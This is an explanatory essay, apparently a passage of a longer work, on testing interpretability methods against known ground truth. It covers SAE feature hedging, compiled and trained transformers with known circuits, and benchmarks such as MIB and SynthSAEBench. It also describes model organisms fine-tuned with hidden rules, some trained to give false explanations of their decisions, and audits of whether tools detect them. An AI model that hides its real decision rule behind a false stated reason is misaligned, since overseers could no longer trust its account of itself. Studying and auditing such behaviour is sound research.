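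Strictly speaking, if *f* ignores inventory and *k* is not zero, *g* does use inventory, because changing inventory alone changes the output. But someone who asks what drives the model's forecasts is probably not asking about this kind of use. A fair test on accounts has to specify which edits to the inputs count.

There is some evidence that the distortion depends on the type of model. Selbæk and Hammer added up a model's partial dependence curves and checked how well the sum reproduced its predictions. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, the R² was 0.905 for a random forest but only 0.541 for a neural network. Rescaling each curve by a single factor raised the neural network's R² by 59%. They suggest the models differ because a forest's outputs stay within the range of values it learned, while a network's can fall far outside that range on feature combinations it has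 never seen, but they did not test this explanation.

Time-series forecasts have the same problem. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, warn that explanations can rest on absurd economic scenarios, such as sustained high inflation with zero interest rates and zero unemployment.

This problem arises easily in practice. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for identifying profitability predictors in Financial Statements*, Piazza, Passacantando and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 300 items, both individual lines and ratios, from the accounts of 327 listed Italian companies to forecast whether return on investment would rise. They then applied marginal SHAP, which must often have combined one firm's lines with another firm's ratios.

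The SHAP ranking was checked by retraining the model on subsets of the items. Accuracy was 0.64 with all of them, 0.61 with only the top 100, and 0.68 without the bottom 100. With at most 327 firms in the test year, the standard error of each figure is nearly 0.03, so these differences are weak evidence. Redundancy weakens the check further, because if SHAP missed a ratio, a retrained model could often rebuild it from the lines in the top 100.

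### Correlated features inside a sparse autoencoder

SAEs do not alter the accounts, but correlation can still mix up the features they find. Suppose a network's internal state stores inventory along one direction and receivables along another at right angles to it. Inventory varies twice as widely, and the SAE has room for only one feature. If the two quantities are uncorrelated, the direction that reconstructs the state best is inventory's own. If their correlation is 0.95, the best direction is

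0.90 × inventory direction + 0.44 × receivables direction

If we ignore the penalty for active features and allow negative coefficients, blending in receivables cuts the reconstruction error from 1 to 0.08. Researchers call this blending *feature hedging*. An analyst would probably label the feature "inventory", since it follows inventory closely. But for a firm one standard deviation above average on both quantities, removing the feature also removes about 98% of the receivables signal. If the network uses only receivables, removing the feature will still change its output, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that the network uses inventory. With inventory on the textbook list, the SAE will then pass the test.

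A larger dictionary can have a different problem, called *feature absorption*. Suppose every firm with a large write-down also reports a loss. The state is *a* for a firm with an ordinary loss and *a* + *b* for a firm that also has a large write-down, where *a* and *b* have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE could learn the directions *a* and *b*. A write-down firm would then have coefficients of 1 and 1, and a penalty proportional to their sum, 2. If the SAE learns *a* and (*a* + *b*)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the same firm's state with a single coefficient of √2, about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every state perfectly, so training selects the second, which has the lower penalty.

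The feature that an analyst labels "loss-making" doesn't activate for any loss-making firm with write-downs. Removing it therefore doesn't change the forecasts for those firms, even if the network lowers its forecast for every loss. This is a flaw in the SAE, and should lower its test score. But a researcher who trusts the SAE might wrongly conclude that the network has learned a strange exception for firms with write-downs.

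### False passes and false failures

The test produces a false failure when it rejects a correct report about the model, and a false pass when it accepts an incorrect one. Each type of confounding can cause both errors.

| Type | False failure | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | The model uses the auditor, and the list names firm size | The model has both inputs but uses only the auditor, and a method that credits correlated inputs names size |
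| Proxy | The model uses interest paid, and the list names debt | Conditional Shapley values give debt credit that belongs to interest paid |
| Exact redundancy | The model reads return on equity, and the list names margin | A method spreads credit over all four numbers, though the model reads one |
| Suppressor | The model subtracts one-off gains, and the list omits them | Pattern gives one-off gains zero, though the model needs them |

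For the first three types, accepting any variable from the right group as a correct answer would wrongly fail fewer sound methods but wrongly pass more faulty ones. For suppressors, the scoring could be made more lenient by not penalising methods for naming unlisted variables, but then a method that names every input would pass.

### Remedies and their limits

One way to build a better answer key is to include a variable only if it improves a forecast based on simpler ones. The auditor's name doesn't belong in the key because it adds nothing to a forecast that already uses firm size. One-off gains do belong, even though they predict nothing alone, because adding them to reported profit raises the R² from 0.5 to 1. The same test is useful for features found by an SAE. If adding "inventory build-up" to firm size and last year's profit doesn't improve the earnings forecast, its correlation with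 earnings is not much of a discovery.

This test doesn't work for redundant variables. For example, return on equity and its three components would all fail it. Researchers can instead add or remove the whole group at once, which shows that the group matters but not which of its variables the model uses.

*Residualisation* subtracts from a variable whatever another variable can predict about it. For the two predictors with a correlation of 0.95, the remainder is x1 − 0.95 · x2. It has less than 10% of the original variance, so a real effect becomes hard to detect. The usual version removes only linear relationships. The direction also matters. Subtracting one-off gains from reported profit leaves recurring profit, which is exactly what the forecast needs. Going the other way, the best prediction of one-off gains from reported profit is half of reported profit, and the remainder is

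d − ½(s + d) = ½(d − s)

The adjusted feature has a correlation of −0.71 with next year's profit, although one-off gains had no correlation with it. The adjustment created a confounded feature by the same mechanism as in the breakfast example.

*Matching* compares firms that are alike on the suspected common cause. In the auditor example, 2% of large firms and 10% of small firms fail whoever the auditor is, so the apparent benefit of a famous auditor disappears. A researcher can also run the trained model on pairs of firms of the same size with different auditors to see whether its forecasts differ. Matching works only for causes that someone has thought of and measured, and it quickly divides the data into very small groups. Ten industries, five size bands and five levels of debt make 250 groups, so the 327 Italian firms would average barely more than one per group. Matching also prevents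 any test of the matched variable itself. Altman's matched sample, for example, provides little evidence about whether size predicts failure.

The natural solution to impossible accounts is to change several entries together so that the balance sheet still balances and all the ratios match. In the balance-sheet table, the firm can buy its extra inventory with cash or on credit. Both edits are realistic, but they may move the forecast by different amounts, because one uses up cash and the other adds debt. The effect of inventory then depends on the transaction, so an explanation has to specify which one it describes. If the forecast falls after the purchase on credit, the model may be reacting to the debt. García-García and colleagues describe a looser approach that restricts hypothetical cases to patterns seen in the historical data. This keeps the cases plausible, but it also keeps the correlations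 that distort the test.

Removing the correlation from the data is the most thorough remedy. A researcher could simulate firms whose margin, turnover and leverage vary independently, and leave return on equity out of the inputs. If the outcome depends on all three, an accurate model has to use all three. The dispute over Shapley values also disappears. In the f = x2 example, the conditional credit for x1 is half the correlation, so it is zero when the correlation is zero.

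Using independent inputs makes the test less realistic. A method that works on them may not work on real accounts, and the ranking of methods can change. Selbæk and Hammer found that SHAP reproduced models slightly less well than partial dependence plots when features were independent, but clearly better on 13 real datasets, with an average lead of 0.096 in R². A model trained on simulated data also may not follow the rule that generated the data. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, attribute this to the Rashomon effect and pair their synthetic datasets with hand-built neural networks.

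## Synthetic tasks and models with a built-in mechanism

Researchers who simulate data know how the outcomes were generated and what predicts them, but this doesn't establish how a model trained on the data computes its predictions.

*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) studies TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on many synthetic tables that can predict missing values in a new table without further training. The researchers generated tables from z = αx + βy with coefficients of their choice, and trained probes to read α and β from TabPFN's internal states. When the states came from separate tables, the probes failed. When the researchers merged the tables into one and added a column identifying which coefficients applied to each row, the probes succeeded, but probably by recognising which table a row came from. Knowing the formula therefore did not reveal how TabPFN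 represents the coefficients, or whether it does.

Researchers can get ground truth about a model's computation only by building the computation into the model or by intervening on the model to measure it.

### Networks with hand-written weights

The most direct approach is to choose every weight. Lee, Wong and colleagues do this in XAI-Units for small networks that read tables. A network that doubles its input, for example, needs only two hidden units:

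2x = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−2x)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an input of 3 gives 6 − 0 = 6 and an input of −3 gives 0 − 6 = −6.

Each network in XAI-Units isolates one behaviour that an attribution method might handle wrongly, much as a software unit test checks one function. In one network, the weight on a numerical input depends on a categorical one, as when income matters more to a credit score for young clients than for old ones. Another network depends on inputs for which zero is meaningful. A heart rate of 0 is a critical reading, but a method that multiplies each input's value by the model's sensitivity to it will always give that reading a score of 0.

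In a third network, some inputs cancel others, and the correct score may be unclear even when every weight is known. Let f = x · (1 − c), with x = 3 and c = 1, so that the output is 0. Changing x alone has no effect, which suggests a score of 0 for x. Shapley values with a baseline of zero give x a score of 1.5, the average of the 3 it adds when introduced before c and the 0 it adds when introduced after. Both scores describe the network accurately, so whoever writes the answer key has to choose a convention. XAI-Units gives no correct scores for two behaviours and uses general metrics instead. One of these, infidelity, did not detect shuffled explanations in Selbæk and Hammer's tests.

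These tests are still good at catching plain errors. Lee, Wong and colleagues used them to find a discrepancy in how a popular library implements an attribution method. On real data, where nobody knows the correct scores, this kind of error could go unnoticed for years.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that translates readable programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the two kinds of layer in a transformer. An *attention layer* moves information between positions in the text, and an *MLP layer* transforms the information at each position separately.

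One of their programs calculates, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". It needs two variables, `is_x`, which is 1 if the character is "x" and 0 otherwise, and `frac`, the average of `is_x` up to that position. For the text "xacx" the values are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

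The compiled transformer stores 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac`. It has four layers:

1. The first attention layer does nothing. It is there only because the architecture has to start with one.
2. The first MLP layer reads the character and writes `is_x`.
3. The second attention layer gives equal weight to every position so far and writes the average to `frac`. At position 4 this is ¼ · (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = ½.
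4. The second MLP layer does nothing.

A circuit-finding method should therefore report layers 2 and 3 and omit the other two. Probes are harder to score. The input already contains the character, so a probe could decode `is_x` before layer 2 computes it.

Compiled transformers are unusual in that most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own place in the internal state. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that they often have more layers than they need.

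Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the internal state into fewer dimensions. They froze all the other weights and penalised any difference from the original layer outputs. The "x" counter worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. A compressed program for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals. It had apparently switched to a different way of encoding where each number should go, so even this small amount of training made the answer key unreliable.

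### Training a network to follow a known algorithm

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks with the known circuit of a compiled model and the weights of a trained one, so they made the circuit part of the training objective. They first assign each variable in the algorithm to a component of a new transformer, such as an MLP layer or an attention head. They then train the transformer using *interchange interventions*, which swap an internal state between two inputs.

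Take the "x" counter again, with "xacx" as the base input and "xxax" as the source. At the last position, the correct outputs are 1/2 and 3/4. Training combines three requirements:

1. With no swap, the network must output 1/2 for the base input.
2. The algorithm runs on the base input with the `is_x` values from the source, and outputs 3/4. The network must also output 3/4 when it runs on the base input and the component assigned to `is_x` takes its state from the source.
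3. When a component outside the circuit takes its state from the source, the output must stay at 1/2.

An earlier method, interchange intervention training, has only the first two requirements. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues added the third and call the result *strict* interchange intervention training. If *b* is the base input, *s* the source, *V* a variable in the algorithm and *U* a component outside the circuit, the two swapping penalties are

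swap loss = difference between algorithm(b, with V from s) and network(b, with V's component from s)

strictness loss = difference between the correct output for b and network(b, with U from s)

To see why the third requirement matters, suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2 and the network adds the outputs of three components, A = 3x + 2, B = x and C = −x. Only A belongs to the intended circuit. B and C cancel, so the output is correct, and swapping A always has the intended effect. With a base input of 1 and a source of 4, swapping A gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, the correct output for 4. But swapping B gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5, so B does affect the output. A method that reported this would be correct about the network but marked wrong by the answer key. The strictness loss penalises this arrangement.

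In practice, components outside the circuit often affected the output after the older training but had little effect after the strict version. The guarantee depends on the intervention. A component outside the circuit may still add a constant to the output, and swapping its state between inputs won't reveal this. When the researchers set components to zero instead, some outside the circuit affected the output. They note that this could mean that the circuits are not entirely correct or that zeroing is an unreliable test.

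The collection contains 86 transformers, all but one of which implement Tracr programs. The other completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. Researchers call this task *indirect object identification*. The model's built-in circuit is a simplified version of one that an earlier team found in GPT-2.

### Which circuit-discovery methods recover the known circuits

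Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of these transformers. ACDC patches out connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. Edge attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, which is much faster. A refined version uses *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient over several steps between two inputs. The other two methods are forms of subnetwork probing, which trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible without changing its behaviour. They scored each method by its AUC for telling connections in the circuit from the rest.

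ACDC did best, but its lead over attribution patching with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. Plain attribution patching did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing on components (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between those two methods.

The result may partly reflect how the researchers trained the networks. The gradients they found were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap in the validation data gave the right output. Small gradients would put subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching at a disadvantage because both rely on gradients, whereas ACDC uses interventions much like those used in training.

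### Faithfulness curves on ordinary models

Ordinary language models have no answer key, so the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* scores most circuits by how well they reproduce the model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, used four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They measured behaviour by *m*, the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer that an altered input would require. The faithfulness of a circuit *C* in a network *N* is

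f = (m(C) − m(nothing)) / (m(N) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every component takes its state from the altered input. If *m* is 5 for the whole network, 1 for nothing and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9.

A larger circuit usually has higher faithfulness, so comparing methods at one size would be arbitrary. Mueller and colleagues have each method propose circuits that contain from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plot faithfulness against size. One score is the area under this curve, which rewards methods for finding components that help with the task. The other, *circuit-model distance*, is the area between the curve and 1, so a perfect score is 0. It also penalises circuits that perform better than the full model, since they leave out components that hurt performance.

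Random circuits score about 0.75 on this distance, as would be expected if faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit holds half the connections and then climbs steadily to 1. The circuits that a person could hope to understand have fewer than 1% of the connections, and they normally contribute no more than about 0.01 to the distance because the area weights all sizes equally.

Mueller and colleagues also used the InterpBench approach to train a fifth model, one with a known circuit for indirect object identification. On this model, they could score methods directly by the AUC for recovering the true connections. The table compares the two kinds of score on the same task.

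| Method | Known circuit, AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over internal states | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, values from altered input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
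| Attribution patching, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across all the tasks. The version over internal states did best on the known circuit and came close to the best result on many of the other tasks.

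The rankings on the known circuit and on ordinary models agree only in part. Exact patching, which tests every connection separately, was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because the method is slow, so they ran it on too few examples, and because testing connections separately misses their joint effects. Information flow routes, which measure similarity between one component's output and another's input without intervening on the model, tied with a leading method on the known circuit but did far worse on the ordinary models.

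Across the ten methods with scores in all three columns, the rank correlation between scores on the known circuit and on GPT-2 is about 0, and between scores on the known circuit and on Qwen about 0.65. The first figure is not clearly due to the artificial model, because the correlation between the two ordinary models is also only about 0.47. The evidence from the known circuit is also limited, since it comes from a single small network on which random rankings averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5.

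The two kinds of score also measure different things. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour without being the circuit the model uses, and a faithfulness curve does not show whether a method has found every relevant connection. Mueller and colleagues added the known circuit for this reason.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find a named variable inside a model. For 17 + 25, a model that adds as schoolchildren do needs a variable for carrying the one. If a method has found this variable, replacing its value with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. *Distributed alignment search*, which uses the hypothesised algorithm to train directions in the internal state, generally did best, while SAE features were no better than the raw numbers in the state. In Llama-3.1, swapping the variable for the correct answer's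 position in science questions had the predicted effect 74% of the time with distributed alignment search, 69% with selected raw numbers and 55% with selected SAE features, averaged over layers.

No method did well at finding the variable for carrying the one. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not contain this variable, so a failure here is as ambiguous as a failure in the accounting test.

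Later entries improved on the first results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on this benchmark, reports that combining several methods worked especially well for finding circuits, as did filtering out components whose effect on the model's behaviour was unstable.

### Artificial internal states for testing SAEs

The InterpBench transformers each perform one task, so they contain too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, instead do without a network and generate the internal states themselves. Each state is a sum of feature directions:

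a = c1 · d1 + c2 · d2 + … + b

Here *d1* is the direction of the first feature, *c1* is its strength, which is usually zero, and *b* is a constant. The standard version has 16,384 features, of which about 34 are active in any one state.

To make features correlated, the researchers draw a normally distributed number for each feature and activate the feature if its number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should be active 5% of the time has a threshold of 1.64. If the numbers for two features are correlated, the features tend to be active together. Some features are subtypes of others, as golden retrievers are of dogs, and can be active only when the broader feature is active.

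The states have only 768 dimensions, so 16,384 directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. This crowding, called *superposition*, is one of the main reasons real networks are hard to interpret. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. So if such a feature is active at strength 5, the state has a component of about 0.75 along the neighbour's direction, even if the neighbour is inactive.

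Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on these states. *Matching Pursuit* SAEs reconstructed the states best but recovered the true features poorly. A standard SAE calculates all its coefficients in one step, whereas a Matching Pursuit SAE selects the feature that best fits the state, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. This gives it more freedom to fit the accidental overlaps between directions. When the researchers increased the crowding, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the states better but recovered the true features less well, while the other types' reconstruction got worse.

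Matryoshka SAEs, by contrast, reconstructed the states poorly but matched the true features best. These SAEs have to reconstruct the state with small subsets of their features as well as with all of them. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms, peaked at about 0.88 for detecting when a feature is active. Logistic regression probes, which learn from the correct labels, averaged 0.97.

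Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction and slightly worsened detection. One would expect this if SAEs blend correlated features, as in the earlier example of inventory and receivables. A researcher who chose an SAE for the earnings network by its reconstruction error might therefore pick one that mixes the two.

These results concern what an SAE recovers from a state. The benchmark has no network or output, so it cannot test whether an SAE finds the features that a model *uses*.

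The known features can also help check other benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds to its comparison SAEs with randomised or shuffled weights and a perfect SAE built from the true features. A trustworthy benchmark should score the perfect SAE well above the damaged ones.

### Measuring importance in a trained model

Researchers can also train a model in the ordinary way on synthetic data and then measure what it uses. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* takes this approach for images, time series and tables. It defines the importance of a part of the input as the change in the model's output when that part is removed or altered:

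importance of part j = f(x) − f(x with part j altered)

This is ground truth about the model's computation, so it holds even when the model is inaccurate. The time-series classifier, for instance, had an F1 score of only 0.63.

The image task uses silhouettes of cartoon birds with parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The original dataset includes birds with missing parts, so a bird without wings resembles the training data. The time series task uses the outline of each silhouette, recorded as distances from its centre. None of the methods closely matched the measured importances in either task. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the best reached 0.38 for images and 0.52 for time series.

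In the table task, the gradient method scored 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients, 0.60 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for LIME. The way the task defines importance nearly guarantees the gradient method a high score. Each of the three inputs takes values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the intervention that defines importance lowers one input by a single step. Gradients also describe the effect of small changes, so the gradient method measures almost the same thing as the intervention.

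That answer key can also be a strange guide to what matters. The labels depend on whether

0.5 · sin(πx1/2) + 0.25 · sin(πx2/2) + 0.125 · sin(πx3/2)

exceeds 0.6. Suppose that a model outputs this sum exactly, and that x1 is 1 and the other two inputs are 0.5. The sum is 0.77. Lowering x1 by one step barely changes it, because the sine curve is flat at its peak, so x1 gets less than a twentieth of the importance of x3. Yet setting x1 to 0 would reduce the sum to 0.27 and reverse the label, while setting x3 to 0 would not. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which compare the input with a baseline, would rank x1 first. They answer a different question correctly, and the benchmark marks them down for it.

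The same choice would arise with simulated firms. A researcher could measure how a trained model's forecast changes when debt rises by 1% or when it falls to zero, and the two measurements could produce different answer keys for the same model.

### Whether failure on an easy test is informative

An objection to these tests is that their models are unlike the ones people want to understand. An InterpBench transformer performs one task, while a language model performs many, using features that nobody has listed. SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a linear direction, which may be false for some concepts. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also warn of "unknown unknowns", properties of real networks that nobody has thought to simulate.

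Developers of these tests generally reply that a method's failure is informative even if its success is not. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar", and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuit in a tiny transformer will not give faithful results on a large one.

This is convincing when the artificial setting is easier in every way that matters to the method. SynthSAEBench probably meets this condition, because SAEs rely on the assumption that features are directions, which is true in its synthetic data. It also reproduces several patterns seen in SAEs trained on language models, including the contrast between Matching Pursuit and Matryoshka SAEs.

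The reply is weaker for circuit discovery. Strict training may shrink gradients, which would make the InterpBench transformers harder for some methods than a natural network of the same size. Exact patching failed on a known circuit but then scored best on GPT-2, though the behavioural measure used there may be misleading. Before treating a failure as decisive, researchers should therefore check whether the artificial model caused it. They can also plant a known rule in a more realistic language model, which reduces the differences from natural networks but makes it harder to be sure what else the model has learned.

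## Rules trained into realistic models

Researchers can train a rule into an ordinary language model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further on a narrow task. The model then contains the rule alongside what it learned from normal training on text, unlike a network trained only on the rule. Researchers call such a model a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

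### Seven hundred and twenty hidden rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. In one of their three scenarios, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten named fields. Five fields have two possible values: brand (Toyota or BMW), color, drivetrain, interior and condition. The other five are numbers: year, horsepower, miles per gallon, seats and price.

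Each rule is a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A tree of depth 2 uses two of the ten fields. If these are price and condition, the rule might be to buy a car under $52,000 only if it is used and a more expensive one only if it is new. Every path tests all the tree's fields, so the rule depends on exactly as many fields as its depth. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 wordings and kept it only if it followed its rule in more than 95% of validation cases.

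They also controlled the reasons the models gave for their decisions. A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because condition = Used". The rest learned the same kind of decisions but gave reasons from a different tree, which shared no fields with the real one.

These conditions matter because a tool that reads internal states is of little use if asking the model works just as well. Zhong and colleagues call this the *elicitation confounder*, and prove a bound on what a tool can add:

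gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

Here *I* is the information that the tool's output carries about the model's decisions beyond what the examples and the model's explanation already reveal. If *I* is zero, even a perfect user of the tool gains nothing. The bound is loose when *I* is above zero, since a gain of five percentage points requires only 0.005 nats of new information.

GPT-5.1 received ten cars with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool on those cars, and wrote down the rule it inferred. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other cars. Besides accuracy, the researchers calculated a *field F1*, which compares the fields in the inferred rule with those that matter to the model. They gave each field 10,000 random values while holding the others fixed, and counted a field as mattering if the decision changed more than 1% of the time. This answer key describes what the model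 computes, so it would be correct even if training had failed to plant the intended rule.

Two of the tools use gradients. One measures how sensitive the decision is to each field's words, and the other, *relevance patching*, calculates similar scores with a modified backward pass. The *logit lens* converts each layer's internal state directly into predicted words, skipping the remaining layers. The table also includes SAE features with their published labels, circuit tracing, and the explanation the model gives when the researchers start its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". All figures are percentages, averaged over the three scenarios.

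| Added to the ten examples | Field F1, no explanation trained | Accuracy, no explanation trained | Accuracy, true explanation | Accuracy, false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6 | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Relevance patching | 78.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 73.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 63.2 | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 62.1 | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
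| Circuit tracing | 60.2 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's explanation | 65.7 | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |

Asking the models worked better than any tool when their explanations were true. Otherwise, relevance patching worked best, while SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing added almost nothing to the ten examples.

Relevance patching improved field F1 much more than accuracy, because knowing which fields matter does not reveal the thresholds. For rules of depth 4, which have 15 decision points, it raised field F1 from 34.0 to 56.7 but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

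The accuracy gains also look smaller against a better baseline. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that samples random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. Without access to the model's internals, it scored 77.1% when models had no explanation training and 78.5% when they gave false explanations, almost matching relevance patching. The program has the advantage of being built to assume that the rule is a tree. Still, some of the tools' apparent benefit may just be information that GPT-5.1 failed to extract from the examples. The field scores are stronger evidence for relevance patching, which scored 78.4 to the program's 68.0.

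### What the tools were reading

To see why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues reduced each tool's output to one score per field and examined what made the scores vary across the five two-valued fields in 80 car-purchase models. A score might vary because some fields always score higher than others, because of the field's value (BMW or Toyota), or because the field is in that particular model's rule, and only this last source of variation is about the decision.

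| Tool | Variance due to which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 2% | 56% |
| Gradient | 5% | 2% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 0% | 2% |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 33% | 2% | 0% |
| SAE, features chosen by gradient | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The relevance patching score for brand averaged 3.0 in models whose rule ignored brand and 10.2 in models whose rule used it. The car's condition appeared in the labels of the most distinctive SAE features an average of about 110 times in models that ignored it and 123 times in models that used it. Color never appeared in these labels. So the features show that the model encodes the text's subject, a used car, which is already clear from the text, but they don't show which attributes the model uses.

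This is good evidence against SAEs as an auditor would normally use them today, but weaker evidence against the features themselves. The SAEs were trained on the original Gemma's internal states, so they may lack features for anything that fine-tuning added. The scores also depend on labels that a language model wrote for other purposes. The features chosen by gradient almost never had labels that mentioned a car's fields, so a feature that carried the rule could have gone unnoticed. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, which might have kept the fine-tuned model's internal states closer to the original's, but it did not help.

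An AI research agent had little more success. It tried 78 versions of the procedure over about 25 hours, and the best reached 82.7% accuracy on the car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching alone. That version still relied on relevance patching, and the agent found no new source of information inside the models.

### Why the rules are random

Suppose an explainer reports "price, condition and year" for every model, as a sensible car buyer might. If all the models used a sensible rule with those three fields, its field F1 would be 1. With random rules of depth 3, it names an average of 0.9 correct fields out of 3, so its average F1 is

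2 × 0.9 / (3 + 3) = 0.3

An explainer that names Altman's ratios for every bankruptcy model, without examining any of them, would get a perfect score on the accounting test. If the rules trained into the models are random, prior knowledge of which variables should matter doesn't help.

They do not rule out a procedure that only correlates fields with decisions and never examines the model's internals. Pando addresses this separately by limiting every tool to ten examples and comparing it with a baseline that uses only those examples.

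Pando also leaves out the main difficulty of accounting data, which is that the variables are correlated. The researchers drew the numerical fields uniformly from their ranges, apparently without regard to the other fields, so a seven-seat car is as likely to have 150 horsepower as 550. This means no field can serve as a proxy for another, whereas receivables can for inventory. The success of relevance patching on Pando is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on correlated ratios.

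### The model organism lottery

Researchers who plant a rule in a model know what the model does, but how they plant the rule may affect how easily a tool can find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* by using different methods to give models the same odd behavior. They used three behaviors: repeating false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and bringing up submarines whenever the subject is military.

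Seven training methods produced 61 models from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Six of the methods train a finished model further on sample responses, on documents that describe the behavior indirectly, or on pairs of better and worse responses, each with or without unrelated data. The seventh puts the altered pairs into OLMo's original preference training, which is closer to how an unwanted behavior might arise by accident.

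A stronger behavior is presumably easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted training until the models in each family showed the behavior about equally often. The table gives results for the submarine models built on OLMo. For the logit lens score, the researchers applied the lens to the difference between the altered model's internal states and the original's, added up the probabilities of the submarine-related words in the lens's top 100, and averaged these totals.

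| Training method | Responses that mention submarines | Logit lens, layer 14 | Logit lens, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, within original training | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Pairs afterwards, with unrelated data | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Pairs afterwards | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Responses afterwards, with unrelated data | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Responses afterwards | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

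At layer 15, the highest score is 20 times the lowest, although the models behave almost identically. The model with that highest score has the lowest score at layer 14. The smallest of these values may be noise, but the large differences are not.

Szablewski and colleagues found similar variation with other tools. An AI investigator using an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's internal states in words, identified the behavior in the trained models 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then made 96 more models by *distillation*, in which a fresh model of the other type (the student) learns from the responses of an altered one (the teacher). The average fell to 16.3% for the students, and to 5.6% for those whose teacher had learned from preference pairs. The researchers suggest that the average may have fallen because the usual training data have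 an unnatural style that leaves traces in a model, and a student does not inherit those traces.

The differences do not seem to be due to chance. Retraining on shuffled data changed the scores little, though the researchers tried this only with the cake models, which are hard to interpret anyway. There is also no simple correction, because the ranking of training methods changed with the behavior, the tool and the base model. Models trained within the original pipeline were usually among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering, but the logit lens was an exception on Italian food. Mixing in unrelated data sometimes made a model harder to interpret and sometimes easier.

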